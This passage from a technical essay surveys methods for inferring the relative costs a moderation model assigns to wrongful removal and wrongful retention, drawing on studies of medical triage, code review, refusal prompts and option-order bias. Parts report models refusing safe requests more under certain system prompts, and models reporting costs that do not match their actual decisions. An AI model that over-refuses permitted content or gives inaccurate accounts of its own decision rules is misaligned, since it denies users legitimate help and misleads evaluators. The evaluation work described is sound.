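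20 C_R ≤ 90 C_K, so R ≥ 20/90 = 0.22

The model also kept 10 violating and 80 permitted posts. Removing all of these would have avoided 10 wrongful retentions but caused 80 wrongful removals:

10 C_K ≤ 80 C_R, so R ≤ 80/10 = 8

R therefore lies between 0.22 and 8. The model might treat a wrongful removal as more than four times as bad as a wrongful retention, or it might treat a wrongful retention as eight times as bad. Without further assumptions, we can't tell which error it treats as worse.

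*A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2011) is the source of this reasoning and calls the condition "No Improving Action Switches". The version published in 2015 lists recovering preferences from choices among its applications. In the theory, people may misperceive their options, but they know from experience how their choices tend to turn out. Such people can make many mistakes and still satisfy the condition. In one example, two prizes swap places at random behind two buttons. Someone who gets the better prize on 80% of their presses of each button can't do better by switching. In another example, the left button has the better prize 80% of the time, but the person presses each button equally often, whichever prize is behind it. This fails the condition because always pressing the left button would be better.

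The condition is much easier to satisfy in moderation, because the two errors can have different costs. The lower bound exceeds the upper one only if the model removes a larger share of permitted posts than of violating ones, so any model that does better than chance satisfies the condition, whatever its cost ratio. With a single table of decisions, the condition helps bound R but hardly tests whether the model minimizes costs.

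The bounds also require the model to have accurate estimates of how often its decisions are right, which is doubtful for a model that receives no feedback on the test set. If it uses a base rate of 10%, both bounds rise ninefold, to 2 and 72. Both are then above 1, so the direction is clear, but only because of that base rate. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a statistical test for whether decision makers such as doctors and judges make systematic prediction mistakes. A model that failed such a test would not meet the assumption behind the bounds.

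More accurate moderators have wider bounds on their cost ratio. Hu's results put the ratio between 0.2 and 9.4 for Qwen2.5-32B, but between 0.9 and 2.0 for the much less accurate Llama-3.1-8B. A perfect moderator's ratio could be anything above zero, for the same reason that decisions on clear posts don't help locate a threshold.

Separating out the borderline posts can narrow the range. Suppose that 40 of the 200 posts in the worked example are borderline, and the model can recognize them as such:

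| | Removed, violating | Removed, permitted | Kept, violating | Kept, permitted | Bounds on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 borderline posts | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 | 1.8 to 5 |
| 160 other posts | 80 | 2 | 8 | 70 | 0.03 to 8.8 |
| All 200 posts | 90 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 0.22 to 8 |

If the same ratio applies to both groups, R must lie between 1.8 and 5, so this model treats wrongful retention as the worse error. The borderline posts almost entirely determine these bounds, even though they make up only a fifth of the set. Some cells contain so few posts that the bounds need uncertainty intervals. For example, one more violating post among those kept would lower the upper bound from 5 to 3.3.

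### A test on a classifier with known costs

A recovered ratio can rarely be checked, because the true ratio is usually unknown. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by training a classifier with error costs they chose themselves. They trained CheXNeXt, a neural network that detects diseases in chest X-rays, to detect pneumonia in a collection of 112,120 images.

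During training, a developer can give errors on pneumonia cases a weight of w and errors on other cases a weight of 1 − w. The classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1. If it minimizes its expected loss, the odds implied by its score should be

score / (1 − score) = [w / (1 − w)] × [p / (1 − p)]

where p is the true probability of pneumonia. With w = 0.5, the score is simply p. With w = 0.99, the classifier should overstate the odds 99-fold, so an X-ray with a 50% chance of pneumonia should get a score of 0.99. This is the same kind of distortion as the factor k that separates a model's own probabilities from the panel's, except that here the researchers know its size and cause.

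Caplin and colleagues compared this prediction with the results for weights of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. They sorted the scores into ten groups and plotted each group's average score against its actual rate of pneumonia. The points lay close to the predicted curve for every weight. The classifier therefore satisfied their version of the "No Improving Action Switches" condition, under which replacing one score with another throughout can't reduce the loss. This is a more demanding test than the moderation bounds, because the classifier had many possible scores and the researchers didn't have to infer the costs. However, the evidence is mainly visual and comes from predictions averaged over repeated training runs, which reduces the noise from individual runs.

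If someone flagged every X-ray that scored at least 0.5 on the classifier trained at w = 0.99, the threshold would correspond to a true probability of 0.01. The formula then gives R = 0.99/0.01 = 99, which is the ratio of the training weights, so inferring the costs from the decisions works in this case.

But CheXNeXt's original developers used a weight of about 0.99 largely because only 1.3% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, so a ratio of 99 doesn't necessarily mean that anyone considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Giving a rare class more weight is a common way to stop a classifier from neglecting it. A guard model trained with extra weight on rare violations could likewise show a high ratio that its developer never intended as a judgment about harm.

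Training weights can also be a poor way to express such a judgment. Caplin and colleagues found that the classifier trained with w = 0.7 gave slightly more useful predictions than the one trained with 0.99, even when they measured the loss with a weight of 0.99 and rescaled the scores accordingly. Its loss was only about 0.4% lower, but they rejected the hypothesis that training with the matching weight was always best (p = 0.001). In an earlier version of the paper, they note that someone who considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm may still do better to train with equal weights. The developer could set the threshold afterwards.

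A language model has no single known pair of weights for wrongful removal and wrongful retention, because its behaviour comes from several stages of training on different data. A developer could still run the same kind of check on a guard model by fine-tuning copies with different known weights and testing whether the removal curve recovers them. If it didn't, ratios estimated for other models would be much less convincing.

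### Choosing a method

The right method depends mostly on what data the evaluator can collect. The table uses the worked examples from above.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Main assumptions | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal curve | A decision and a violation probability for each post, with posts on both sides of the switch | Noise favours neither decision, and the curve has roughly the right shape | A threshold and a ratio with an interval (t = 0.3, R = 2.33) |
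| Signal detection, equal variances | The shares of violating and permitted posts removed, and an assumed base rate | Evidence follows two bell curves of equal width | One ratio for each base rate (1.6 at 50%, 14 at 10%) |
| Signal detection, unequal variances | The same, plus scores or ratings that give several cutoffs | Evidence follows two bell curves | The equal-variance ratio divided by s (2.8 at a 50% base rate, if s is 0.57) |
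| Bounds | The shares of violating and permitted posts removed, and an assumed base rate | The model knows how often its decisions are right | A range (0.22 to 8 at 50%, 2 to 72 at 10%) |

An evaluator with a set of graded borderline cases should fit the removal curve, since it is the only one of these methods that directly locates the point where the model switches from keeping content to removing it. For a published benchmark that reports only error rates, the bounds are safer than a single signal detection estimate. Evaluators should report either result with the base rate used to calculate it.

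The bounds also serve as a check on the curve. If the curve gives a ratio of 2.33 but the bounds for the same posts run from 3 to 9, a model with a ratio of 2.33 would have done better to keep every post it removed. Its decisions would be too noisy, or too loosely connected to violation probability, for the ratio to describe them well.

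## Whether models act on a consistent cost ratio: evidence from medicine and other decisions

A fitted removal curve gives a cost ratio for almost any set of decisions, even inconsistent ones. If the ratio describes the model, it should predict most of the model's individual decisions, and it shouldn't change much when the evaluator words the request differently. The best evidence on both points comes from medicine, where researchers have asked models for probabilities and decisions about the same patients and inferred cost ratios from the answers. Medicine suits this work because datasets often record who turned out to be ill, and because doctors are used to weighing the two errors unequally. Yamin and colleagues point out in their study of emergency triage that protocols for stroke and sepsis are designed to allow false alarms in order to avoid missing a case.

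A missed illness corresponds to wrongful retention and a false alarm to wrongful removal, so R is the cost of a missed illness divided by the cost of a false alarm.

### How well one ratio predicts a model's decisions

An earlier study by Yamin and colleagues covered four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. It used the same models whose stated probabilities they had tested on those tasks. Each model could diagnose illness, rule it out or defer, so the researchers inferred the cost of deferring as well as R.

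To check the fit, they calculated a consistency score, which is the percentage of decisions that match the recovered costs:

consistency = 100 × (1/n) × Σ 1[a_i = a_i*]

Here a_i is the model's decision for patient i, and a_i* is the decision with the lowest expected cost, given the model's stated probability and the recovered costs. The bracket equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the recovered costs are 1 for a false alarm, 3 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the model gives a patient a 0.3 probability of illness, the expected cost is 0.7 for diagnosing illness, 0.9 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the decision counts as consistent only if the model deferred.

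When the prompt didn't mention costs, the scores ranged from 61% for Llama-4 Scout to 82% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. One set of costs therefore explains most of the decisions, but about a fifth to two fifths are inconsistent with it.

A high score can also be weak evidence of a consistent cost ratio if the model makes the same decision nearly every time. The highest score for a single task was 98.6%, for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes. If a model nearly always defers, a deferral cost close to zero will predict its decisions almost perfectly. Similarly, a moderation model that removed every post would be 100% consistent with any sufficiently high ratio. An evaluator should therefore compare the score with how often the model makes its most common decision.

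The triage study is closer to moderation because the model had only two options. The prompt described a patient's symptoms and asked whether the patient should go to the emergency room immediately, yes or no. Yamin and colleagues tested six GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, each at three reasoning levels, on 1,248 patient descriptions. A model's stated probabilities and its recovered cost ratio generally predicted 80% to 100% of its decisions.

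This is better than in the diagnosis study, partly because the models were newer and partly because the most common answer makes up at least half of all decisions when there are two options, but may make up only a third when there are three. The number of descriptions also overstates the evidence, because the set contains only 78 distinct medical situations, each in 16 versions that differ in details such as the patient's race and sex.

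Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found even closer agreement when they offered models coding contracts that paid $1 for a correct program and charged $1 for an incorrect one. The contracts came in 512 sequences of nine, and a model could see the results of its earlier contracts in the sequence. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers grouped the decisions by the model's profit so far and found the threshold that best separated accepted from declined contracts in each group. For every model, nearly all decisions fell on the correct side of their group's threshold.

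A model that maximized expected profit would accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success. The models were risk averse, so they required a higher chance. A threshold of 60%, for example, implies that losing $1 is 1.5 times as bad as gaining $1 is good. All the models overestimated their chances of success, so decisions that were reasonable given their beliefs still earned less than they could have.

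The contract results probably overstate the models' consistency. Each model gave its probability and its decision in the same reply, so the decision could have influenced the probability. The researchers also fitted a separate threshold for each level of profit, which can fit the decisions more closely than a single threshold would.

Models can also have consistent preferences and still be sensitive to irrelevant details. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) inferred models' attitudes to risk from their choices between investment portfolios. The models rarely made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But they often gave identical portfolios different weights when the researchers swapped the portfolios' labels or positions.

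### The costs that models report

Asking a model for its cost ratio would be much easier than inferring it from hundreds of decisions. In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues asked each model what costs it would use, both for the task in general and for particular patients. They then measured how often the model's decisions matched those costs.

| Model | Costs recovered from decisions | Costs reported for the task | Costs reported for particular patients |
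|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The reported costs described the models' behaviour less well in every case, though the difference was small for Llama-4 Scout. All the models tended to report a higher R, and so a greater weight on missing an illness, than their decisions implied.

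The comparison somewhat favours the recovered costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions used to score them. This advantage is probably small, since there were only two ratios to fit. The option to defer complicates the comparison more. On diabetes, the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its recovered costs 98.6% of the time and its reported costs 0% of the time, most likely because it deferred almost every case while its reported costs favoured deciding instead. Some of the gap in the table may therefore reflect the cost of deferring rather than R, and the gap might be narrower for a moderation model that can only keep or remove.

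Even so, if a moderation model reports that wrongful removal is three times as bad as wrongful retention, an evaluator should treat this as a prediction to test against the model's decisions.

### How the ratio changes with the model and the prompt

In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues recovered a cost ratio for each of the 18 configurations when the prompt gave no priorities. All of them weighed a missed emergency more heavily than an unnecessary referral, but the strength of that weighting ranged from moderate to strong and varied between reasoning levels of the same model. A platform that lowered a moderation model's reasoning level to save money might unknowingly change the model's cost ratio, so an evaluator should report the reasoning level along with the ratio.

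Adding information to the prompt can also change the recovered costs. In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues gave models either their own earlier probability or a reference probability, which for heart disease and diabetes came from patient data. Decisions became much more consistent, scoring 85% to 100% with the model's own estimate and 90% to 99% with the reference probability, but they implied a higher cost of deferring than before.

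The researchers tested this more formally by predicting how much a model's decisions would improve with the reference probabilities. If the probabilities changed only what the model believed, predictions based on its original costs should have tracked the actual improvements. Instead, the two had a slightly negative correlation (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers used the costs recovered after adding the probabilities.

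If a moderation platform puts a classifier's score into a language model's prompt, the model may follow a clear threshold that differs from the one it uses without the score. The evaluator should therefore measure R with the prompt that the platform uses.

### Asking a model to use a particular ratio

Another way to test whether a recovered ratio means anything is to state a ratio in the prompt and see whether the model's decisions change to match. The most encouraging evidence comes from the triage study, in which Yamin and colleagues used seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. In one prompt, they assigned a cost of 10 to a missed emergency and 1 to an unnecessary visit, and asked the model for the decision with the lowest expected cost.

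GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning turned on followed the requested ratios closely across most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to the requested ratio, and their recovered ratios stayed high regardless of it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction at every reasoning level, but too little, especially at extremes such as 0.1 and 100, so their recovered ratios covered a narrower range than the requested ones.

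It isn't clear why the Claude models respond less. They may avoid missing most emergencies or referring nearly everyone, regardless of the prompt. Their stated probabilities may also cluster in a way that makes extreme thresholds hard to estimate, since a cost ratio of 100 corresponds to a threshold of about 1%. Stating the threshold instead of the costs gave similar results across the models, so difficulty converting costs to a threshold is probably not the main reason.

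Models responded less evenly in the diagnosis study, which used older models. Yamin and colleagues measured how far each recovered ratio moved from its original value towards the requested one, on a logarithmic scale. If a model started with a ratio of 2 and the prompt asked for 8, a recovered ratio of 4 would be halfway. They counted anything between 80% and 120% of the way as on target. GPT-5 with high reasoning was on target most often, although its ratios still moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's ratios moved in the wrong direction in 25% of settings and tended to fall short. Llama-4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek R1 was the most likely to move in the wrong direction. Moves in the wrong direction were more common for R than for the cost of deferring.

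A model that responds to costs may be reacting to the numbers in the prompt without understanding which error they apply to. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They gave four open models descriptions of 768 patients and asked them to classify each patient's diabetes risk in one word, HIGH or LOW. The prompts stated 11 cost ratios, from 1:20 to 20:1, in three wordings.

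In one part of the test, the cost of a missed diagnosis rises from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, which should make HIGH more likely. In the other, the cost of a false alarm rises from 2 to 20 times that of a missed diagnosis, which should make LOW more likely. A model that reacts only to the larger number will shift in the same direction both times.

Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed. The two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, passed with the original wording but failed with the other two. When the prompt described a missed diagnosis as "20-fold more serious" than an unnecessary alert instead of 2-fold, Qwen-2.5-32B moved towards LOW for 766 of the 768 patients, which is the opposite of what the instruction requires.

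The models did have the necessary information. A simple classifier could identify from their internal activations which error the prompt treated as worse, and another could use the activations to predict diabetes about as well as standard machine learning methods. In most cases, however, the models didn't combine the two correctly when choosing a label. The study tested 2024 models that answered without reasoning. It measured shifts in the token probabilities of the labels but didn't infer cost ratios from them. The study is still relevant to guard models, which are often small and output a label directly.

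### When costs change the probability

Telling a model how costly each error is should change its decision threshold but not its probability estimate. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested this on code review in *When Policies Change Probabilities*. They asked four models to judge 720 software patches, half of which had failed their tests. For each patch, they asked for the probability of failure and a decision to accept or reject. In one version of the prompt the two errors had equal costs, and in the other accepting a bad patch was ten times as costly as rejecting a good one. The prompt also included the corresponding threshold, 0.5 or about 0.091.

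Changing the costs moved the stated probabilities by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, although the patches and the evidence were identical. Some of this was ordinary variation between answers, but for three of the four models the shift was clearly larger than when the researchers repeated the same prompt. The probabilities rose for some models and fell for others, so no single correction would fix them. Mistral-medium-3.5 gave the printed threshold as its probability in 37 of the 80 cases in one group.

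Three of the four models followed their stated probabilities on 88% to 98% of decisions, but under the 10:1 costs all four did worse than a rule that rejected every patch. GPT-5.5 had the most accurate probabilities when the prompt included no costs, but the highest losses under the 10:1 prompt. When a model produces a probability and a decision together, consistency between them is therefore weak evidence that the decision is good.

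The diagnosis study found a similar shift. Adding costs to the probability question typically moved the answers by 0.11 to 0.22, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 when Yamin and colleagues repeated the question unchanged. For most of the models, the shift had little effect on the recovered ratios. The median change in R was between 0.12 and 0.20 for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, but 0.59 for Llama-4 Scout. An evaluator who wants to test several cost ratios on a moderation model should therefore measure its violation probabilities once, without mentioning costs, and use them for every ratio.

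### Why the findings conflict

Two further studies found that models often ignore the costs they are given. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on 200 cases from 20 datasets in areas such as finance, medicine and education. Each case was combined with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing the decision, including insurance, betting and trading. The prompts never stated the probability threshold for acting, so the model had to work it out. Without step-by-step reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it gave in the same answer.

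In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of λ, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, only 12% to 62% of decisions matched the model's own confidence.

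The table compares these results with the others.

| Study | Options | Threshold used to check decisions | Decisions that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues, diagnosis | Ill, not ill or defer | Fitted to the decisions | 61–82% |
| Yamin and colleagues, triage | Refer or don't refer | Fitted to the decisions | Generally 80–100% |
| Barkan and colleagues, contracts | Accept or decline | Fitted to the decisions | Close to 100% |
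| Kudum and colleagues, code review | Accept or reject | Printed in the prompt | 88–98% for three of four models |
| Yamin and colleagues, small models | Act or hold | Calculated from stated costs | 50–75% |
| Wang and colleagues, hard questions | Answer or abstain | Calculated from stated penalties | 12–62% |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from which threshold they used. Models' decisions agree fairly well with a threshold that researchers fit to them, and much less with one that the model has to derive from stated costs. The same model can show both results, because it can follow its own threshold while ignoring the one its instructions imply. An evaluator can therefore infer a moderation model's default ratio as long as the fitted threshold describes its decisions well.

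With reasoning, GPT-5-mini followed stated costs well in the triage study, but in Wang and colleagues' experiment only 26% of its decisions matched its confidence. One possible reason is that models strongly tend to answer questions rather than abstain. The choice in Wang and colleagues' experiment was between answering and abstaining, while in the triage study it was between two answers, "yes" and "no". Moderation is also a choice between two answers, removing or keeping a post, so the triage result is probably the better guide to it.

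The failures in Wang and colleagues' experiment were also often near misses. GPT-4.1-mini broke the rule in 85% of its decisions, but on average its confidence fell only about 7 percentage points short of the threshold. Even an error that small can lower the score considerably when a wrong answer loses 100 points.

Reasoning seems to help a lot. When Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues asked the small models to compare expected costs step by step, the three most capable ones contradicted their stated probabilities in only 5% to 8% of decisions. Fine-tuning on worked examples reduced this to below 2% for familiar descriptions of the decision. It helped less with unfamiliar descriptions, on which two of these three models did worse than before fine-tuning. A developer could train a guard model to apply a chosen ratio in the same way, but would need to test it on policies and prompts that weren't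 in the training data.

### What carries over to moderation

The medical studies show that an evaluator can recover a cost ratio from a model's yes-or-no decisions and that, for capable models, the ratio can predict most of those decisions. An evaluator could apply the triage procedure to moderation almost unchanged and check it by stating several cost ratios in the prompt. For example, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* sets a removal threshold of 0.167 for its moderation experiments, which corresponds to a ratio of 5. If the evaluator stated that ratio and recovered something close to 5, the estimate of the model's default ratio would be more credible.

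A model's cost ratio in medicine doesn't carry over to moderation. A model that weighs a missed emergency ten times as heavily as an unnecessary referral may weigh the two moderation errors equally, or treat wrongful removal as worse. The harms are different, and the training that shaped the model's decisions probably is too.

A more basic difference is that whether a post violates a policy depends partly on how people interpret the policy, while a patient either has diabetes or doesn't. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives models different definitions of unsafe content. One covers content with severe or prominent sensitive expressions. Another covers only content that provides actionable details of a harmful procedure, so a request for such details counts as safe. Learning more about the request wouldn't show which definition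 is right.

This affects what the model's probability means. Suppose two moderation models both remove a post that contains a reclaimed slur. One applies a strict reading of the policy, assigns an 80% chance of a violation and has a ratio of 1. The other applies a lenient reading, assigns a 30% chance and has a ratio of 4. Their stated probabilities distinguish the models, but the strict reading may itself come from training that favoured caution. The first model could therefore be just as inclined to restrict speech, even though its ratio suggests that it weighs the two errors equally. In diabetes diagnosis, patients' outcomes would show which probability was too high, but a moderation panel may be split over the same question as the models.

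This problem also arises in medicine to some extent. The triage study reused cases from an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, which reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. The main comparison had 64 clear emergencies and 512 non-emergencies, and left out 384 cases in which physicians weren't sure whether the patient needed emergency care immediately. The service caught about 48% of the emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the non-emergencies. Yamin and colleagues describe this as a strong priority on saving resources.

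The bounds from the previous section suggest otherwise. The service made about 51 unnecessary referrals to catch about 31 emergencies. If its decisions reflected those odds even roughly and minimized total harm, it must have treated a missed emergency as at least 1.7 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The upper bound on this ratio is about 14. A second comparison used all 1,248 cases and counted the uncertain ones as emergencies, which made slightly more than half of the cases emergencies. Yamin and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini caught 42% of these emergencies and wrongly referred 8% of the other cases, which puts the ratio between about 0.2 and 1.5.

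The two ranges are close but don't overlap, and most of the difference comes from how the researchers treated the cases that divided or puzzled physicians. Moderation has many more such cases, and a graded borderline set consists largely of them. The labels given to these cases affect the outcome ratio but not the own-belief ratio, so an evaluator should calculate the outcome ratio under more than one reasonable reading of the policy and report whether it stays on the same side of 1.

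## What shifts the threshold when error costs have not changed

Suppose a model starts removing posts at a violation probability of 0.5 when the question is "Should the platform remove this post?", but at 0.1 when the question is "Should the platform keep this post?" The inferred cost ratio is 1 for the first question and 9 for the second. The posts, the policy and the harm from each error are the same, so something other than the error costs must have moved the threshold.

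### A preference for one answer

One possible cause is that the model tends to answer "No" whatever the question. Such a model keeps too many posts when asked whether to remove them, and removes too many when asked whether to keep them.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency with FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions. Each question describes a physical situation, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. The questions aren't about moderation, but they come with a scale of evidence that doesn't depend on a panel's votes.

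The scale counts how many steps a situation is from normal. If the room starts at v and the tool moves it by m steps, the evidence for using the tool is

|v| − |v + m|

This is how much closer to normal the tool brings the room, and "Yes" is correct when it is above zero. Two tools and two rooms give four questions:

| | Humidifier (m = +2) | Industrial dehumidifier (m = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Very dry room (v = −2)** | 2 − 0 = +2, yes | 2 − 5 = −3, no |
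| **Dangerously wet room (v = +3)** | 3 − 5 = −2, no | 3 − 0 = +3, yes |

Language models classified the tools, but the formula determined every score and answer. Dong and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve, much like the removal curve, to the answers of each of 44 open models. The slope measures how well a model tells good actions from bad ones. The crossing point, where the model answers "Yes" half the time, is above zero if the model approves of actions less often than it should.

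With reasoning turned off, 21 models had a well-estimated crossing point, which was above zero for 18 of them. Within a model family, larger models generally had steeper slopes, but size didn't determine the crossing point. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size, had crossing points of 2.18 and −1.10.

The median model answered "Yes" for 13% to 17% of harmful actions, 40% of actions that left things no better, and 43% to 52% of helpful ones. The models' answers therefore depended on whether an action did harm, but hardly at all on how much it helped, which the fitted curves did not show. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of "Yes" answers never reached one half, so the crossing point was extrapolated. A fitted removal curve could obscure the same pattern, so an evaluator should plot the raw removal rates before trusting the threshold.

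To separate caution from a preference for "No", Dong and colleagues gave 16 models three reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. "No" now favours acting. If e is the model's threshold on the evidence and h is its preference for "No", measured on the same scale, then

original crossing point = e + h

reversed crossing point = e − h

Half the sum of the two crossing points gives e, and half the difference gives h. The results varied widely between models:

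| Model | Original crossing point | Threshold on the evidence, e | Preference for "No", h |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 2.56 | −0.86 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.62 | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| phi-4 | 1.45 | 2.19 | −0.74 |

GLM-4-32B and Qwen3-14B looked equally cautious at first, but GLM-4-32B's apparent caution was mostly a tendency to answer "No". The same was true of three Qwen3.5 models. The other twelve models remained cautious after the correction for this tendency, and phi-4 became more so.

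An evaluator has to reverse the question to detect this, because ordinary rewording would not have revealed it. When the researchers rephrased the question in five ways that kept "Yes" as the answer in favour of acting, at least 15 of the 16 models stayed above zero each time.

In the opening example, the same calculation turns crossing points of 0.5 and 0.1 into a threshold of 0.3 and a ratio of 2.33. The preference for "No" raises the threshold by 0.2 for one question and lowers it by 0.2 for the other. If the evaluator fitted the curve to log-odds, they should average the log-odds instead, which gives a threshold of 0.25 and a ratio of 3. Both calculations assume that the two questions produce equally steep curves. The evaluator should check that assumption, because the reversed questions gave noisier results in FLIPACT.

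A given preference for "No" also moves the threshold further when a model's decisions are noisier. A preference of 2 in log-odds shifts the threshold by 0.2 when the removal curve has a slope of 10, but by 0.02 when the slope is 100.

An evaluator can't measure the preference on one task and subtract it from results on another. Crossing points on FLIPACT were almost uncorrelated with the models' leaning on two of four other benchmarks, and only weakly correlated with it on a third. The evaluator therefore needs to ask reversed questions about the moderation posts themselves.

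### The order of the options

Models can also favour an option because of its position in the prompt. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this by asking six small open models whether a human or an AI had written various German texts. Each model had a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further to act as an assistant. The study presented every text with the answer options in both orders. The base version of OLMo 2 labelled 89% of short chat messages as AI-written with one order and none with the other.

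Across all the models, swapping the options changed the signal detection criterion by 0.78 on average. It changed sensitivity by only 0.16, in no consistent direction. For a moderation model with a sensitivity of 2, a change of 0.78 in the criterion would change the estimated cost ratio nearly fivefold.

The effect of option order may be smaller in moderation. Many of Laubrock's models could hardly tell the two kinds of text apart, and order probably matters more when a model has little else to go on. But borderline posts also provide weak evidence, so an evaluator should present each post in both orders. Averaging the two results only works if the model removes some posts and keeps others in each order. If it removes every post when "remove" comes first, its threshold in that order is somewhere below the whole range of posts, so there is no definite value to average.

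### Stating a base rate

The base rate that a model assumes also affects its decisions, and an evaluator can test this by stating one in the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a violation after reading a post are

p / (1 − p) = L × π / (1 − π)

Here π is the stated base rate and L is the strength of the evidence, measured as a likelihood ratio. The threshold t depends only on the error costs, so when the base rate changes, a cost-minimizing moderator should update its probability that each post breaks the rules but keep t the same.

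Raising the stated base rate from 20% to 80% raises the prior odds from 1/4 to 4. The odds of a violation should then rise 16-fold for every post, or by ln 16 = 2.77 on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a model has a ratio of 4, and the panel's probabilities reflect a set in which half of the posts are violations:

| Stated share of violations | Model's own probability at the switch | Evidence needed, L | Panel's probability at the switch | Own-belief ratio | Outcome ratio |
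|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 4 | 16 |

The outcome ratio changes 16-fold even though the model's priorities stay the same. If the own-belief ratio also changed, the model would be treating the base rate both as a fact about the posts and as a reason to be stricter or more lenient.

Laubrock ran this kind of test by telling the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% made the models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons and less likely in none. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both 20% and 80%, which left no room for a shift.

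However, the size of the response was usually wrong. The log-odds should have risen by 2.77, which multiplies the odds by 16. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40 on average, multiplying the odds by 1.2 to 4. Five of the six post-trained models overreacted, with increases of 3.67 to 10.93, which multiply the odds by 39 to more than 50,000. Wording also affected the size of the response. Gemma 3 4B's increase fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence gave the human share first.

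These figures come from the token probabilities of the two answers, so they may combine a change in belief with a change in readiness to answer "AI". The post-trained models also gave more extreme scores in general, which may explain some of the overreaction. For moderation, the evaluator should ask the model for a violation probability in a separate conversation under each stated base rate. If the odds of a violation rise about 16-fold and the own-belief ratio stays the same, the model is using the information properly.

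The 16-fold rule fits posts that are doubtful because evidence is missing. It fits less well when people disagree about what the policy means, because a high stated share may also suggest that the labellers read the policy strictly.

### System prompts and policy text

Operators usually give a model standing instructions in a system prompt, which can shift its threshold without making its judgments more accurate. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests. They used eight kinds of system prompt, each written at three levels of clarity. The prompts stressed priorities such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification. Refusing a safe request corresponds to wrongful removal, and failing to refuse an unsafe one corresponds to wrongful retention.

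All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The average criterion was 0.302 when the prompt stressed refusing and 0.553 when it stressed answering. With a sensitivity of about 2.4 and a base rate of 50%, these correspond to cost ratios of about 0.48 and 0.27. Of the variation that other factors left unexplained, the kind of prompt accounted for 29% in the criterion but only 8% in sensitivity.

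Clearer prompts also made models more likely to refuse. The criterion fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones, and to 0.363 when the explicit prompts included a rule for uncertain cases. Sensitivity barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

Some of these shifts are reasonable. An operator who tells a model to refuse whenever it is unsure, or whose moderation policy includes "when in doubt, remove", is expressing a view about which error is worse, and a model that obeys should change its threshold. The ratio then reflects the operator's priorities as well as the model's. An evaluator who wants the model's default should delete such sentences from the policy and keep only the text that defines a violation.

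The refusal results are only a rough guide to moderation. The three most advanced models received only 28 to 30 requests each. The analysis also counted clarifying questions, about a third of all responses in the experiment, as non-refusals, but a model that can only keep or remove a post can't ask for clarification.

Changing the policy should change a model's decisions, but only on content that the old and new policies treat differently. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* tested this by keeping the content the same and changing the definition of "unsafe". It used the sensitive-language and usable-instructions definitions described earlier, and a third based on whether the author endorsed harm. GPT-4.1 rated six features of each text, and fixed rules turned the ratings into a correct label for each definition. In a sample of 200 texts,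 the majority view of five human annotators matched these labels 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the definition.

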